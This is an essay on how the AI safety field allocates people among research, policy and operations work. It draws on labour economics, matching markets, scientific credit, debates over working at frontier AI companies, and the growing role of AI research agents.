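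Giving every reader the same advice can't by itself make 2% of them retrain. If all 1,000 readers follow it, either all of them retrain or none do. Otherwise, the number depends on how many ignore the advice, which the adviser doesn't control. An adviser could ask each reader to retrain only if a 50-sided die lands on 1. That would give 20 recruits on average, and between 15 and 25 about four times in five, but it would select people regardless of whether they would be good at the job.

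Too many people may retrain even when they know the odds. Suppose there are 20 posts, each filled post adds 5 units of good, and each person who retrains gives up 2 units of good from other work. With 50 equally able applicants, each has a 40% chance of a post and expects to contribute 0.4 × 5 = 2 units, which is exactly what she gives up. People who consider only their own chances may therefore keep entering until there are 50 applicants. The community then gains 100 units from the posts and loses 100 from retraining. With only 20 applicants, it would gain 100 and lose 40. Like Sophie, the charity doctor, each applicant beyond the 20th can get a post only by displacing somebody else.

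Trying to correct the advice can cause another shortage. Suppose 20 vacancies open every year, and the 30 people who missed out keep applying. An adviser hears that competition is fierce and tells new readers not to apply. In the second year, 20 of the 30 are hired. In the third year, the remaining 10 fill only half the vacancies, and the adviser hears that the job is a bottleneck again.

### Are research fellowships a present-day case?

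Thousands of people are now finishing AI safety research fellowships, and the field has too few senior researchers to supervise them. This situation resembles the biomedical case more than the engineering one, because funded places bring people into the field directly, whether or not there are jobs for them afterwards. Employers also expect to need fewer junior staff.

But fellowships usually last months, so programmes can adjust their intake much faster than universities could. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* reports that many research fellowships accept fewer people than they have room for, which suggests that they aren't expanding just to fill places. Demand may also grow fast enough to absorb the extra researchers, which would be consistent with Syverson's point about engineering. And some of today's juniors will become the supervisors the field lacks, if they can find work in the meantime.

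It is therefore too early to call this an overshoot. The most useful evidence would be the share of each cohort in paid safety work six months, one year and two years after finishing, including fellows who are hard to trace. If that share fell from one cohort to the next while the number of fellows rose, the field would probably be training too many juniors. It would also help to know the number of suitable applicants per junior post, how long fellows take to find a first job, and the share who become supervisors within five years.

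Researchers should also count people who take one fellowship after another. In biomedicine, an oversupply of PhDs kept graduates in temporary research posts for longer. If researchers ask only whether people are still in the field, someone on a third fellowship might look like a success.

Zurek thinks new training programmes could still help if they attract more senior people or prepare people for jobs that are hard to fill. She finds that the field trains few generalists compared with researchers, although operations and field-building both need generalists. The field could therefore have too many trainees for one kind of work and too few for another.

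### How to avoid a rush

Someone deciding whether to train needs to know how many others are already training. If there will be 20 vacancies next year and 12 suitable people are already training, only eight of the 1,000 readers (0.8%) should retrain. Fellowship organisers could publish how many people they are training for each kind of job and when they will finish. This would give readers the kind of information that engineering students seem to have used to avoid crowded classes.

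The number of vacancies is harder to forecast. Ryoo and Rosen conclude that governments shouldn't pay to train engineers ahead of demand unless they know more about the future market than the people in it. A large funder of AI safety might meet that condition, because it knows which organisations it plans to expand. An outside adviser who knows only what employers want today probably doesn't.

Employers could also publish how many people applied for each post and how many were good enough to hire. The number of strong candidates, which the recruiter saw rise from two or three to about ten, is a much better measure of competition than the number of applications, many of which may be careless. If the recruiter and the employers who were struggling had all published these figures by job title in 2022, readers could have seen which operations posts were crowded.

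Advisers can also give different readers different advice. Suppose 40 of the 1,000 readers have managed a growing team. If the adviser recommends the job only to them and half apply, there will be 20 applicants, all with relevant experience. In individual conversations, an adviser can track how many people have decided to move and recommend something else once there are enough. 80,000 Hours suggests that readers ask hiring managers how they compare with other applicants for operations, research and other work. That would help sort people by ability, although a busy manager can't answer hundreds of readers.

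Readers can protect themselves by learning skills that stay useful if they don't get the job. Tanya Singh, quoted by 80,000 Hours, says that operations skills transfer easily between organisations and causes. For people who can't start in operations right away, 80,000 Hours recommends a promising start-up with 10 to 100 employees, where they would gain experience that other employers value. Specialists in one narrow area of AI safety might find their skills harder to use elsewhere, which is a drawback of 80,000 Hours' advice that people in a community should specialise more.

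A good fallback reduces the loss from a rush but can also make the rush bigger. Suppose the 30 unsuccessful applicants in the earlier example could each do 1.5 units of good with their new skills. The community would then gain 45 units instead of nothing. But with that fallback, people who considered only their own prospects might keep retraining until 140 were competing for the 20 posts, which would bring the gain back to zero.

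## What can do the work of prices in allocating people?

A high starting salary for engineers is evidence that employers are short of them and a reason to become one. Students may respond years late, but they do so without anyone having to survey employers or advise each student. Wages also sort people who can do several jobs. Suppose employers in research, policy and operations each offered Ana a wage equal to the good she would do there minus the slot price. Her offers would be 7, 8 and 6, and if she took the highest, she would work in policy, where the community needs her.

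This works only if employers can pay for the good a worker does. A company that hires someone to make its AI model faster can charge its customers more, but a policy institute that prevents a disaster helps billions of people, hardly any of whom pay for it. The institute's offers therefore depend on donors. If it can offer Ana only 5 of the 8, she goes to research, and if an AI company offers her 20 for commercial work, she may leave safety altogether.

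80,000 Hours adds that markets work best for simple goods such as pencils, whose quality buyers can easily judge. Employers find it much harder to judge a researcher or a manager, even after hiring one. Someone whose aims differ slightly from the employer's may also do work quite different from what the employer wanted.

### What employers pay

The highest salaries in AI have little to do with safety, so they are poor evidence of how much anyone would reduce the risk of a catastrophe. Epoch AI's *The economics of superstar AI researchers* (2026) gives rough annual figures, from about $50,000 for a postdoctoral researcher to over $30 million for a few stars at the leading companies. Stars earn this much partly because almost a billion people use ChatGPT, so a small improvement reaches an enormous market, and partly because two good researchers can't always replace one excellent one. Epoch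 AI imagines a company with enough computing power for ten large experiments, where a star would learn something from three and a very good researcher from two. A second very good researcher would mostly learn from the same two. The star can therefore earn many times as much for being slightly better, and competition between companies raises the salary further.

Pay for safety research is lower but still high. In early 2026 Anthropic advertised a post in alignment research, which tries to make AI systems act as people intend, at $315,000 to $340,000 plus equity. Another Anthropic advert, *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science*, offered $350,000 to $500,000. Some nonprofits come close. METR, which measures what AI systems can do on their own, offered $250,000 to $450,000 for a senior research post, and more for exceptional candidates. METR's *Careers* page describes its base salaries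 as "competitive with top AI labs". But a nonprofit can't give its staff shares, and Anthropic's could be worth a great deal.

There are no reliable pay figures for comparable policy and operations posts. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* reports only that technical posts typically pay better than field-building posts. That difference probably has more to do with what AI companies pay programmers than with which job AI safety needs more.

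### Would higher pay help?

Jon Behar argued from supply and demand that an employer should be called talent constrained only if it offers competitive pay. Employers who pay too little to attract enough suitable applicants should expect a shortage. Behar thought this also explained why juniors were plentiful and experienced people scarce. A recent graduate gives up little by joining a nonprofit. Someone with 15 years' experience may give up hundreds of thousands of dollars a year, is more likely to have children and a mortgage, and probably gets less out of belonging to a movement. If good candidates could earn $75,000 at other nonprofits and $150,000 in business, Behar would start by offering about $100,000.

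One reader had heard it argued instead that people who really want to work for an organisation hardly care whether it pays 60% or 90% of the market rate, so raising pay attracts few more of them. Behar agreed that this is true of some people, but thought many others couldn't consider the job at 60%.

*Think twice before talking about ‘talent gaps’* (80,000 Hours, 2018) gives reasons to doubt that higher pay would fix a staff shortage. Raising pay for new hires can mean the cost of raising everyone else's salary too, and the shortage may exist because searching and training take so long, which money does little to change. Higher pay can also attract people who want the job for the wrong reasons. This is a serious worry in safety research, where a manager often can't tell for years whether the work was useful.

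Recent evidence from outside AI safety supports Behar. AIM, which helps people start charities, used to pay all its staff roughly £42,000 to £55,000. At least three times in 18 months, it lost its preferred candidate over a gap of about £5,000 a year. In an April 2026 survey, 47% of its staff said they relied on a partner, family or friends to make their finances work. AIM now lets staff in London ask for what they need, between £40,000 and £90,000. The average salary rose by about £10,000, which would cost at least £200,000 a year for a staff of more than 20.

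So some candidates do respond to pay, and an employer can help those with greater needs without giving everyone the same rise. But £5,000 is far less than the gap between most nonprofits and an AI company. AIM's salaries also ignore seniority, performance and market rates by design. They make a job possible for a parent with debts, but nobody could use them to find out which jobs are hardest to fill.

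In an essay from around 2020, Xu argued that even a lot of money buys surprisingly little talent. He expected that many of the best researchers on catastrophic risks could earn $1 million a year in finance. At that salary, $10 billion buys 10,000 years of research, or 250 careers of 40 years each. Over five years, though, the same money would pay for 2,000 people, about as many as some estimates of the whole AI safety field. Xu's stronger reasons are that many talented people don't care much about money and that an employer has to trust researchers whose work it can't check. A Rethink Priorities employee replied that the organization had hired many researchers, some of whom wouldn't otherwise have worked on these problems, and could hire more with more funding. Another reader thought Rethink Priorities was recruiting from a community that others had spent years building, rather than from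 the open market.

Higher pay can also lead nonprofits to bid against each other. If two bid for the same experienced manager, donors pay more without gaining a second manager, and she may go to the employer with more money even if a smaller one needs her more. An agreement between the nonprofits to cap pay would probably break American antitrust law.

### When a lot of new money arrives

In the earlier example of earning to give, 30 people like Dave donated $2 each so that 30 people like Carlie could do direct work, for a total of 90 units. Suppose a new donor offers $120, enough to pay all 60 of them. If nobody had to handle the money, the Daves should all switch from earning to give to direct work, which would raise the total to 120.

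But somebody has to decide where the money goes. Suppose each grantmaker can place $20. The first Dave to become a grantmaker uses up $4, counting his salary and the donation he no longer makes. The other $16 lets four more Daves move into direct work, so he adds 4 units, whereas he would add only 1 by doing direct work himself. Once there are six grantmakers, all the money is in use, the other 24 Daves do direct work and the total is 114. Neither a seventh grantmaker nor another donor would add anything until more people who can do direct work arrive.

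AI safety may be near the beginning of this sequence. In spring 2026 Zurek cited a prediction market that gave Anthropic an 84% chance of selling shares to the public by the end of March 2027. Anthropic filed to do so in October 2026. Its seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, and many employees may give too. How much of this money will go to AI safety, and how soon, is unknown.

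New funders also need grantmakers, and look for them among the same experienced people. In its advert for a *Program Officer, AI Model Safety*, the OpenAI Foundation asks for at least three years in AI safety, ideally including hands-on research. Foundations can grow quickly. Longview Philanthropy went from 4 grantmakers to 10 in a year, but Zurek suspects that growing much faster would lower quality.

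Other donors may still matter. By Zurek's estimate, well over half of the philanthropic money in AI safety comes from Coefficient Giving, which doesn't fund some categories of projects. Someone who earns to give may still add a lot by supporting those projects, but will probably add less than before by giving to the same places as the new foundations. The new money may also increase the supply of workers. Anthropic employees who sell their shares may no longer need a high salary, so they could work for a nonprofit that couldn't match their pay.

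### Employers who look beyond their own vacancy

A research institute choosing between Ana and Ben could partly make up for the lack of prices by asking what each would do if it turned them down. If it hires Ben and sends Ana to the policy employer, it loses 2 units of research, but the community's total rises from 18 to 21.

If the institute turns Ana down, she may not get the policy job either. If she then leaves the field and the policy job stays empty, the total is only 12. The institute should therefore turn her down only if she has more than a two-thirds chance of getting the policy job. It can avoid this risk by offering her the research post, telling her about the policy job and giving her time to apply.

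Passing on the people an employer does reject is much safer. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* proposes several cheap ways for fellowships to do this:

- Rejection emails could list similar programmes that are open or about to open.
- Programmes could tell applicants who met the standard that they missed out only for lack of room.
- People who nearly got into one programme could go straight to the interview stage of another.
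- Organisations could keep a shared database of promising candidates they turned down.

Many application forms already ask for permission to share an applicant's details, and some programmes recommend people to each other. Such referrals could help a lot, because selection is partly luck and even similar programmes, such as MATS and the Astra Fellowship, may select for different things.

A shared database could also spread mistakes. 80,000 Hours describes how one person's bad impression of somebody can pass to a second person and then to a third, who hears it from both and mistakes it for two independent opinions. If employers share their verdicts, an applicant who does badly in one interview may lose five chances instead of one. Sharing work samples and the reasons for a verdict would be safer than sharing scores.

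Employers also have little incentive to give up their best applicant. A funder who judges the institute by its own research sees 8 units instead of 10, and may never learn what Ana did in policy. Funders that support both organisations are best placed to notice her contribution there.

### A central match

A central match collects rankings from applicants and employers and uses them to assign jobs. David Gale and Lloyd Shapley described the standard method, deferred acceptance, in *College Admissions and the Stability of Marriage* (1962). Applicants apply to their first choice. Each employer holds on to its best applicant so far and rejects the others, who apply to their next choice. The employer can drop that person if someone better applies. When the applications stop, the provisional choices become final.

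Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe each rank the posts by how much good they would do there, and employers rank them in the same way. Ben applies to research and the team provisionally accepts him. Chloe also applies to research, but the team prefers Ben, so she applies to operations, which provisionally accepts her. Then Ana applies to research, the team drops Ben for her, and Ben goes to policy. The total is 10 + 4 + 4 = 18, the same as when the research team chose first.

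This outcome is stable, meaning that no applicant and employer would both prefer each other to their assigned matches. The best arrangement, worth 21, is unstable because Ana and the research employer would prefer each other. A ranking doesn't show that Ana barely prefers research while Ben would do twice as much good there as in policy. If Ana ranked policy first for the community's sake, or the research employer ranked Ben first because Ana had somewhere else to go, the same procedure would produce the best arrangement. So a match doesn't replace slot prices, because its users have to take other people's options into account before they submit their rankings.

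A central match can bring order to hiring. In the 1940s American hospitals competed for new doctors by making offers earlier and earlier, until some were hiring students two years before they graduated. Since the early 1950s a central match has filled these posts, and it now handles more than 40,000 a year. The economist Alvin Roth compared similar schemes in Britain in *A Natural Experiment in the Organization of Entry-Level Labor Markets* (1991). The schemes in Edinburgh and Cardiff produced stable outcomes and lasted, while doctors and hospitals abandoned the unstable ones in Newcastle and Birmingham. Two small unstable schemes did survive.

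Matching doesn't fix shortages either. Roth showed in *On the Allocation of Residents to Rural Hospitals* (1986) that a hospital with empty posts in one stable outcome gets exactly the same doctors in every other stable outcome. So changing the procedure can't fill an unpopular hospital's posts unless it produces an unstable result. A match would also leave an operations post empty if no suitable person wanted it.

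Research fellowships are the part of AI safety most like medical training, because they take groups of juniors at set times and know roughly how many places they have. With a joint match, applicants would not have to accept one programme before hearing from another. A match would suit most other jobs badly, because small organisations hire one person at a time, throughout the year, and sometimes create a post because a good candidate has turned up. New doctors also stay in their match because they need a hospital post to go on to practise, whereas a promising safety researcher can leave for an AI company.

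### Certificates of impact

Certificates of impact would create a price by paying for good work after it succeeds. As 80,000 Hours describes them, someone who has done something valuable issues a certificate for it and auctions it to donors. Buyers can resell the certificate, so they have a reason to judge the work's value accurately, and workers have a reason to do more of whatever sells for the most. If certificates for good operations work sold for more than those for research papers, people who could do either would have a reason to move into operations.

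Most people can't wait years for their pay, so investors would have to advance it. If a project had a 10% chance of producing a certificate worth $2 million, an investor might pay up to $200,000 for it at the start, but less in practice because of the risk and delay.

Harmful projects are a problem for this market, because a certificate can't sell for less than zero. Suppose a project is equally likely to do $1 million of good or $1 million of harm. Its expected value is zero, but an investor would sell the certificate for $500,000 on average, since nobody has to pay if the project does harm. In AI safety, the market might reward someone for publishing a risky experiment.

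Buyers may also never learn what safety work achieved. If no catastrophe happens, it will be hard to tell which policy paper helped, or whether any did. The price would then depend on what future donors believe, and as long as one foundation supplies most of the money, it would largely reflect that foundation's opinion. Successes also usually involve several people, so the researcher and the head of operations would still have to agree on how to divide the certificate. 80,000 Hours thinks the idea might be more efficient than the way nonprofits now raise money, but accepts that it has many complications.

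### Credit

Scientists already compete for credit. In *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990), the philosopher Philip Kitcher argued that people who want personal credit may divide themselves among projects better than people who each choose the most promising one.

For example, suppose ten researchers are working on a problem that only one of two methods can solve. There is a 60% chance that it is method A and a 40% chance that it is method B. Each person who tries the right method has an independent 50% chance of success, and everyone who tries it is equally likely to get the credit.

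| How people choose | On A | On B | Chance of a solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone picks the likelier method | 10 | 0 | 59.9% |
| Each person seeks credit | 6 | 4 | 96.6% |
| Best division | 5 | 5 | 96.9% |
| Each person seeks credit, but B earns half as much | 8 | 2 | 89.8% |

If all ten choose A, each has about a 6% chance of the credit. Someone who moves to B alone has a 20% chance, so people will move until no one can gain by moving, even if none of them care about the community. With six on A and four on B, someone who left B for A would reduce their chance from 9.4% to 8.5%.

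In science, credit usually goes to whoever makes a discovery first. Michael Strevens argued in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (2003) that this rule divides researchers efficiently among projects when a second success adds little to the first. That fits the search for a proof, but it fits much safety work less well, because a second team that repeats a safety test or builds another layer of protection can be very useful.

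Even where only the first success matters, credit can draw too many people to the same project. *Mechanisms for (Mis)allocating Scientific Credit* (Jon Kleinberg and Sigal Oren, 2011) studies this problem. Suppose two equally able researchers can each work on project X, worth 10 units, or Y, worth 6, and each has a 50% chance of success at either. If both choose X, the total expected value is 7.5 and each can expect 3.75 units of credit. If one moves to Y, the total rises to 8, but that researcher's expected credit falls to 3, so both stay on X.

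Kleinberg and Oren proved that assigning credit in ways that look unfair can correct this. If the community treats success at Y as though it were worth 8, a researcher who moves to Y can expect 4, so one of them will move. Giving the more famous researcher all the credit whenever both succeed at X also works, because the other can then expect only 2.5 from X and moves to Y.

People who share an aim shouldn't need credit to divide themselves well between methods. Someone who cares only about solving the problem, and knows that nine others are on method A, can see that she would add less than a tenth of a percentage point there and 20 points on B. If the ten chose one after another this way, they would reach the best division, five and five. Kitcher's argument is about people who ask which method is most promising, when they should ask where another person would help most. But they can answer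 the second question only if they know what the others are doing. Most people who want to prevent a catastrophe would also like some recognition, so credit will influence them whether or not the community plans it.

In AI safety that influence favours research. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* points out that leaders elsewhere usually gain status and money, but that someone who founds or runs a safety organisation often gets no more of either than a technical researcher. The last row of the table shows a milder bias between two methods, where success with B earns half as much credit and only two people work on it. If success with B earned no credit, nobody would work on it, and the chance of a solution would fall back to 60%.

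Operations is in a worse position than method B because nobody in operations can earn credit by being the first to discover something. Funders and employers would have to create the credit deliberately. They could name operations staff in published work, or pay a head of operations more than a researcher with similar experience. Kleinberg and Oren's result suggests that while too few able people choose operations, the reward may need to be larger than the job's importance alone would justify.

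## Can people who disagree about priorities still divide the work?

Every table so far has assumed that everyone agrees how much good each person would do in each post, but people in AI safety often disagree about this. They all want to avoid a catastrophe, but they differ over which catastrophe is most likely, what would prevent it, and whether some of the field's best-known employers are increasing the risk.

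Joe Carlsmith described several of these differences when he left a foundation for Anthropic. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, he wrote that he worried more than his typical new colleague about AI systems escaping human control, and so might give less weight to other dangers, such as AI-powered authoritarianism. He also distinguished "safety progress" (learning how to make powerful AI safe) from "capability restraint" (slowing or halting its development), and he wants both. Someone who thinks only restraint can work will value policy jobs highly and most technical jobs little, and someone who expects restraint to fail will do the reverse.

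### Should safety researchers leave AI companies?

In October 2026 Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, wrote an open letter to the researchers he had trained, titled *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. Bengio (2026) argued that safety work at the companies building the most capable AI isn't doing enough to slow a dangerous race and sometimes conflicts with their main goal of releasing the next model. He rejected the argument that America has to beat China, or one company its rivals, because he thought none of them was ready to build AI safely. He also distrusted the reasons people give themselves for staying, because he had played down the risks for years so that he could keep doing work he loved.

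Bengio was recruiting too. He founded LawZero, a nonprofit in Montreal that is trying to build AI that is safe by design, and he wrote that Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to its work. It lacked time and people. His recruiting gives him an interest in the conclusion, but it also means some of those who leave would have somewhere useful to go.

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 9 September because he feared that AI could cause human extinction, and public attention to AI risk surged over the next few days, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye*. Calls for a slowdown from the heads of AI companies added to that attention. A week or two before Coxon resigned, Joe Benton had left Anthropic's safety team for the independent evaluator METR. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to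 hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) doubts that there will be enough political will to restrain AI while nobody outside the companies can see what is happening inside them.

Carlsmith's case for working at Anthropic is the strongest because he accepts much of what its critics believe. He puts the chance that AI destroys humanity's future in double digits. He thinks no company has an adequate plan for superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human), and that a wiser world wouldn't let any of them build it yet. But he thinks the world is probably better off with Anthropic than without it, because a leading company can set an example in testing for danger, share credible evidence of what it finds and support regulation. All of these help with restraint, so wanting a slowdown isn't by itself a reason to work elsewhere. He also thinks one employee's work there could do good even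 if Anthropic did more harm than good overall.

*Reasons for and against working on technical AI safety*, an essay by someone about to join a leading company's safety team, adds that people inside learn how these companies really develop and release AI. Bengio concedes that company staff have far more information and resources than the public. Staff can also speak up together. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta asked the US government for tools to slow AI if necessary (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*). Such a letter is newsworthy because its signers still work at the companies, but it doesn't show that they can change what their employers do.

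Much of this disagreement is about how hard the AI safety problem is. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, writes that Anthropic looks great to people who think its approach can solve the problem, and that things look grim for everyone if the problem is much harder than that. Two people could therefore agree about what a safety researcher at Anthropic does and still disagree about whether she should work there.

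Benton says many of his former colleagues fear that less conscientious people would replace them if they left. That is a weaker reason to stay than it sounds. Suppose Gita does 10 units of good on a company's safety team and could do 6 at a nonprofit, in a post nobody else would fill. If she leaves and an outsider who does 8 units replaces her, the total rises from 10 to 14. Even if we count the company's safety work as good, she should stay only if her replacement would do less than 4. But replacements would probably get worse if many people followed Bengio's advice at once, so the case for leaving could be stronger for the first person than for the fiftieth. Someone who thinks the company's safety team does harm wouldn't be troubled by less effective replacements.

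### When filling a post well is a loss

Disagreement also changes the value of freeing a colleague for other work. Suppose Gita is instead considering a post at a research institute, where she would do 6 units of good and Hal, who would otherwise take it, would do 5. If she takes it, Hal will join an AI company's safety team. The good she adds by taking the post therefore depends on how one values Hal's new job.

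| View of Hal's work at the company | What Gita adds at the institute |
|---|---|
| It does 8 units of good | 6 − 5 + 8 = 9 |
| It makes no difference | 6 − 5 + 0 = 1 |
| It does 8 units of harm | 6 − 5 − 8 = −7 |

Someone who holds the last view would want Gita to leave the institute post to Hal, even though she is better at it. They might also prefer a mediocre person to a brilliant one on the company's safety team, if they think good safety work mainly helps the company release its next model sooner. But a critic can wish that a company didn't exist and still want its safety team to be good.

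For risky decisions, 80,000 Hours suggests following the median view in the community, and avoiding actions that many others consider harmful unless there are very strong reasons to go ahead. Otherwise the least cautious person decides for everyone. In an example from Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, scientists accidentally create an airborne form of HIV. Most of them want to keep the discovery secret, but one mentions it at a conference and soon everybody knows.

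This rule works well for deciding whether to publish a dangerous result, because keeping quiet is usually the safer choice. It is less useful to someone deciding whether to leave a company's safety team. Bengio thinks staying may add to the danger, while others think leaving would, so whatever that person decides, many people will consider it harmful.

### How two people who disagree can trade

Disagreement can also make cooperation more valuable. Suppose X can produce 4 units of technical work or 2 of policy work, and Y can produce 2 units of technical work or 4 of policy work. X values a unit of policy work three times as highly as a unit of technical work, and Y does the reverse. Each scores the result by their own values.

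| Where they work | Technical work | Policy work | X's score | Y's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X in policy, Y in technical work | 2 | 2 | 8 | 8 |
| X in technical work, Y in policy | 4 | 4 | 16 | 16 |
| Both in policy | 0 | 6 | 18 | 6 |
| Both in technical work | 6 | 0 | 6 | 18 |

If X and Y each work on their own priority, both score the result 8. If they swap, both score it 16, because each priority now has the person who is better at it. But once Y is in policy, X can raise her own score to 18 by returning to policy, which would cut Y's score to 6. Y has the same incentive to switch back. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because each person does better by breaking the agreement whatever the other does, but both do worse if both break it than if both keep it.

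Whoever moves to the other person's priority loses 2 points, and the other person gains 10. But if X valued policy work only one and a half times as highly as technical work, she would score 4 for her own technical work and 3 for her policy work, so she would choose technical work without any promise from Y. They need an agreement only when their disagreement about value is larger than the difference in their abilities, which here is two to one.

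They don't need complete trust, though. Suppose Y moves first, and X will follow only if she sees him do it. If *p* is the chance that she follows, Y should move when

16*p* + 6(1 − *p*) > 8,

which means when *p* is greater than one in five. Stronger disagreement requires more trust. If each valued their own priority a hundred times as highly as the other's, the chance would have to be almost one half, because Y would be giving up much more if X let him down.

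80,000 Hours points to tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran in 1980, in which computer programs repeatedly played the prisoner's dilemma against each other. The most successful program, "tit for tat", cooperated at first and then copied its opponent's previous move. Reputation can make people keep promises in the same way. But careers have few rounds, and each lasts for years. If X and Y agree to swap for five years and X goes back to policy at once, she comes out ahead only if Y takes more than four years to return to technical work. Four years is a long time to take, but some people in his position could never return because their technical skills would be out of date.

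People can also make such concessions without a bargain. 80,000 Hours imagines someone choosing between two options that she values at 10 and 11 units, while others in her community value them at 30 and 10. It suggests she will often do better to take the first, because the others' opinion is evidence that she has undervalued it and the goodwill she earns may be repaid later. X's move to technical work is similar, but her 2 points might represent a whole career, which is a lot to give up for goodwill.

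### Working outside one's preferred cause

*Comparative advantage in the talent market* proposes that people in effective altruism trade in this way across whole causes. In its example, Allison cares most about animal suffering but has a doctorate in machine learning and experience in policy. Bettina, an economist who used to campaign for farm animals, has come to think AI is far more important. Each could find an acceptable job in her preferred cause, but both causes would do better if Allison worked on AI and Bettina on factory farming.

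The usual objection is that people do poor work when they don't believe in it. The essay replies that many people in effective altruism have changed causes at least once, so motivation can change. Its author thought that watching videos of factory farms would probably make her care more about animals. She suspected that motivation wasn't people's real objection, since hardly anyone discussed how to change it. In the example of X and Y, whose abilities differ a lot, the swap would be worthwhile unless each became less than half as productive. If each were only 25% better than the other at the work they swapped into, a 20% fall in productivity would cancel the gain.

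One commenter works on biological risks although he thinks AI is the bigger danger. He found this easy enough because he considers both very important. He had earlier worked on public health in rich countries and struggled with motivation, even though he thought the work was worthwhile. He expected people who traded places across causes as different as animal welfare and the far future to struggle in the same way. This is one person's experience, but it suggests that trades within AI safety, such as between technical and policy work, are more realistic than Allison and Bettina's.

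He also warned against trying to change one's beliefs to fit a job, since someone who talks herself into one convenient belief may become less careful about others. Learning to enjoy operations is safer, because she doesn't have to believe anything false. But beliefs can drift without anyone trying to change them. Bengio's account of his own career is an example, and Carlsmith accepted that working at Anthropic might distort his views. He didn't want to promise never to move closer to his colleagues' opinions, though, because they might sometimes be right. Drift could even help X keep the agreement, because if she came to value technical work more, she would be less tempted to return to policy. But she would also stop favoring policy when she advises younger people or decides where to donate.

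Promises are hard to check as well. Y can see where X works, but he can't see how highly she values policy. If she would have chosen technical work anyway, he gives up his own priority and gets nothing for it. The essay suggests that people may not trade because they expect that nobody else will. It proposes that people who already work outside their preferred cause should say so publicly, so that others know they exist and can give them credit.

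According to the essay, direct swaps are usually impractical because two people rarely want to exchange careers at the same time. It suggests finding a donor to fund the cause that someone leaves. X loses 2 points by moving to technical work, so a donation that paid for two-thirds of a unit of policy work would make up for it. A donor who shared Y's values would gain more than 9 points from the exchange, assuming the money would otherwise have achieved nothing. X can also check that the donor has paid, which is much easier than checking what another person would have done with their career.

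### Belonging to several communities

Most people in AI safety also belong to other groups, such as a profession, a political movement or a circle of friends. 80,000 Hours describes these groups as rings around a person, with groups in the outer rings sharing fewer of her aims and mattering less to her decisions.

A person's comparative advantage can differ from one group to another. A doctor who has learned to program might be an ordinary engineer within AI safety, but her medical training would be rare in effective altruism as a whole, as Greg Lewis's was. She should compare herself with others in AI safety if she cares only about AI, but with the larger group if she thinks pandemics are nearly as important.

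Groups that were once allied can also come to disagree. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that people working on AI safety were among Anthropic's closest allies for most of its history. By November 2026, some prominent figures saw the company as a threat. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Nolan that many researchers he knew thought Anthropic was the company most likely to get everyone killed. Anthropic answered that it was trying to make companies compete on safety. Someone who used to count a colleague's move to Anthropic as a gain may now count it as a loss, even if the job hasn't changed.

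People on both sides still value some of the same work. 80,000 Hours notes that people with different values can share an interest in research on priorities, because all of them want better information. Both sides may also value independent testing of AI systems. Benton wants it because he thinks it would help restrain the companies, and Carlsmith hopes companies will share credible evidence of danger. People who disagree about Anthropic could therefore use a single table to fill posts at METR, as long as the candidates don't come from the companies. When somebody like Benton moves from Anthropic to METR, a critic of Anthropic counts both his departure and his new work as gains, while a supporter has to subtract the work he would have done at Anthropic.

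## How does AI that does research change which work people should do?

The tables so far include only people. AI agents (systems that carry out whole tasks on their own) now do part of the research at the leading companies, so the tables should include a row for them too. An agent can fill many posts at once, limited mainly by computing time.

### Better at everything, but short of time

Suppose a safety institute has 100 hours of computing time a week and one employee, Ana, who works 40 hours. It needs 40 policy briefings a week and otherwise wants to run as many experiments as it can.

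| Worker | Experiments per hour | Briefings per hour |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 10 | 2 |
| Ana | 1 | 1 |

The AI has an absolute advantage in both experiments and briefings. If it writes the briefings, it spends 20 hours on them and runs 800 experiments in the other 80. Ana can run another 40, for a total of 840. If Ana writes the briefings, the AI can run 1,000 experiments. Both workers can divide their time, so Ricardo's ratio test applies. The AI gives up five experiments for each briefing and Ana gives up one, so she should write the briefings.

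As long as computing time is scarce, Ana can add something, because any work she does frees the AI for other work, but she may not add much. Suppose a new model writes 20 briefings an hour and runs experiments no faster than before. It needs only two hours for the briefings. If Ana wrote them, the AI could use those two hours to run 20 more experiments, whereas she could run 40 herself. She should switch to running experiments, but she would still add only a fifth of the 200 she used to add.

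Now go back to the first model and let computing time grow. Suppose only 1,000 experiments a week are worth running.

| Computing hours | Experiments without Ana | Experiments with Ana | Ana adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 800 | 1,000 | 200 |
| 110 | 900 | 1,000 | 100 |
| 120 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 |

With 120 hours, the ratio test still assigns Ana to briefings, since nobody's abilities have changed. But her work adds nothing, because it only frees up AI time that has no other use.

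An institute that can buy more computing is limited by money instead. Ana's 40 briefings save 20 hours of computing, which is worth $2,000 if an hour costs $100 and $200 if it costs $10. At the lower price, the institute would do better to spend her salary on computing.

Computing is still scarce in late 2026. *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI's September report, describes how new security rules restricted work on its Astra model in August. The computing used for one kind of training on Astra-class models fell by 59% in a week, but greater use of other models made up for about 85% of the drop, so researchers evidently had other uses for the capacity. The shortage may affect nonprofits more. OpenAI valued the median researcher's use of agents in October at $2,400 a day at list prices. Over 250 working days that is about $600,000, more than the $450,000 at the top of METR's advertised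 pay range for a senior researcher.

### What the agents can do so far

In November, OpenAI estimated in a second report, also called *Research acceleration* (2026), that its agents had completed without help 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success on tasks of four to eight hours rose from 13% to 35% over the same period, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). Researchers chose which tasks to delegate, and the mix changed, so some of the improvement may come from better choices of task.

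The average hides wide differences between tasks. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software* that agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models to users. High-level planning made up a tiny share of what OpenAI's agents produced between January and August.

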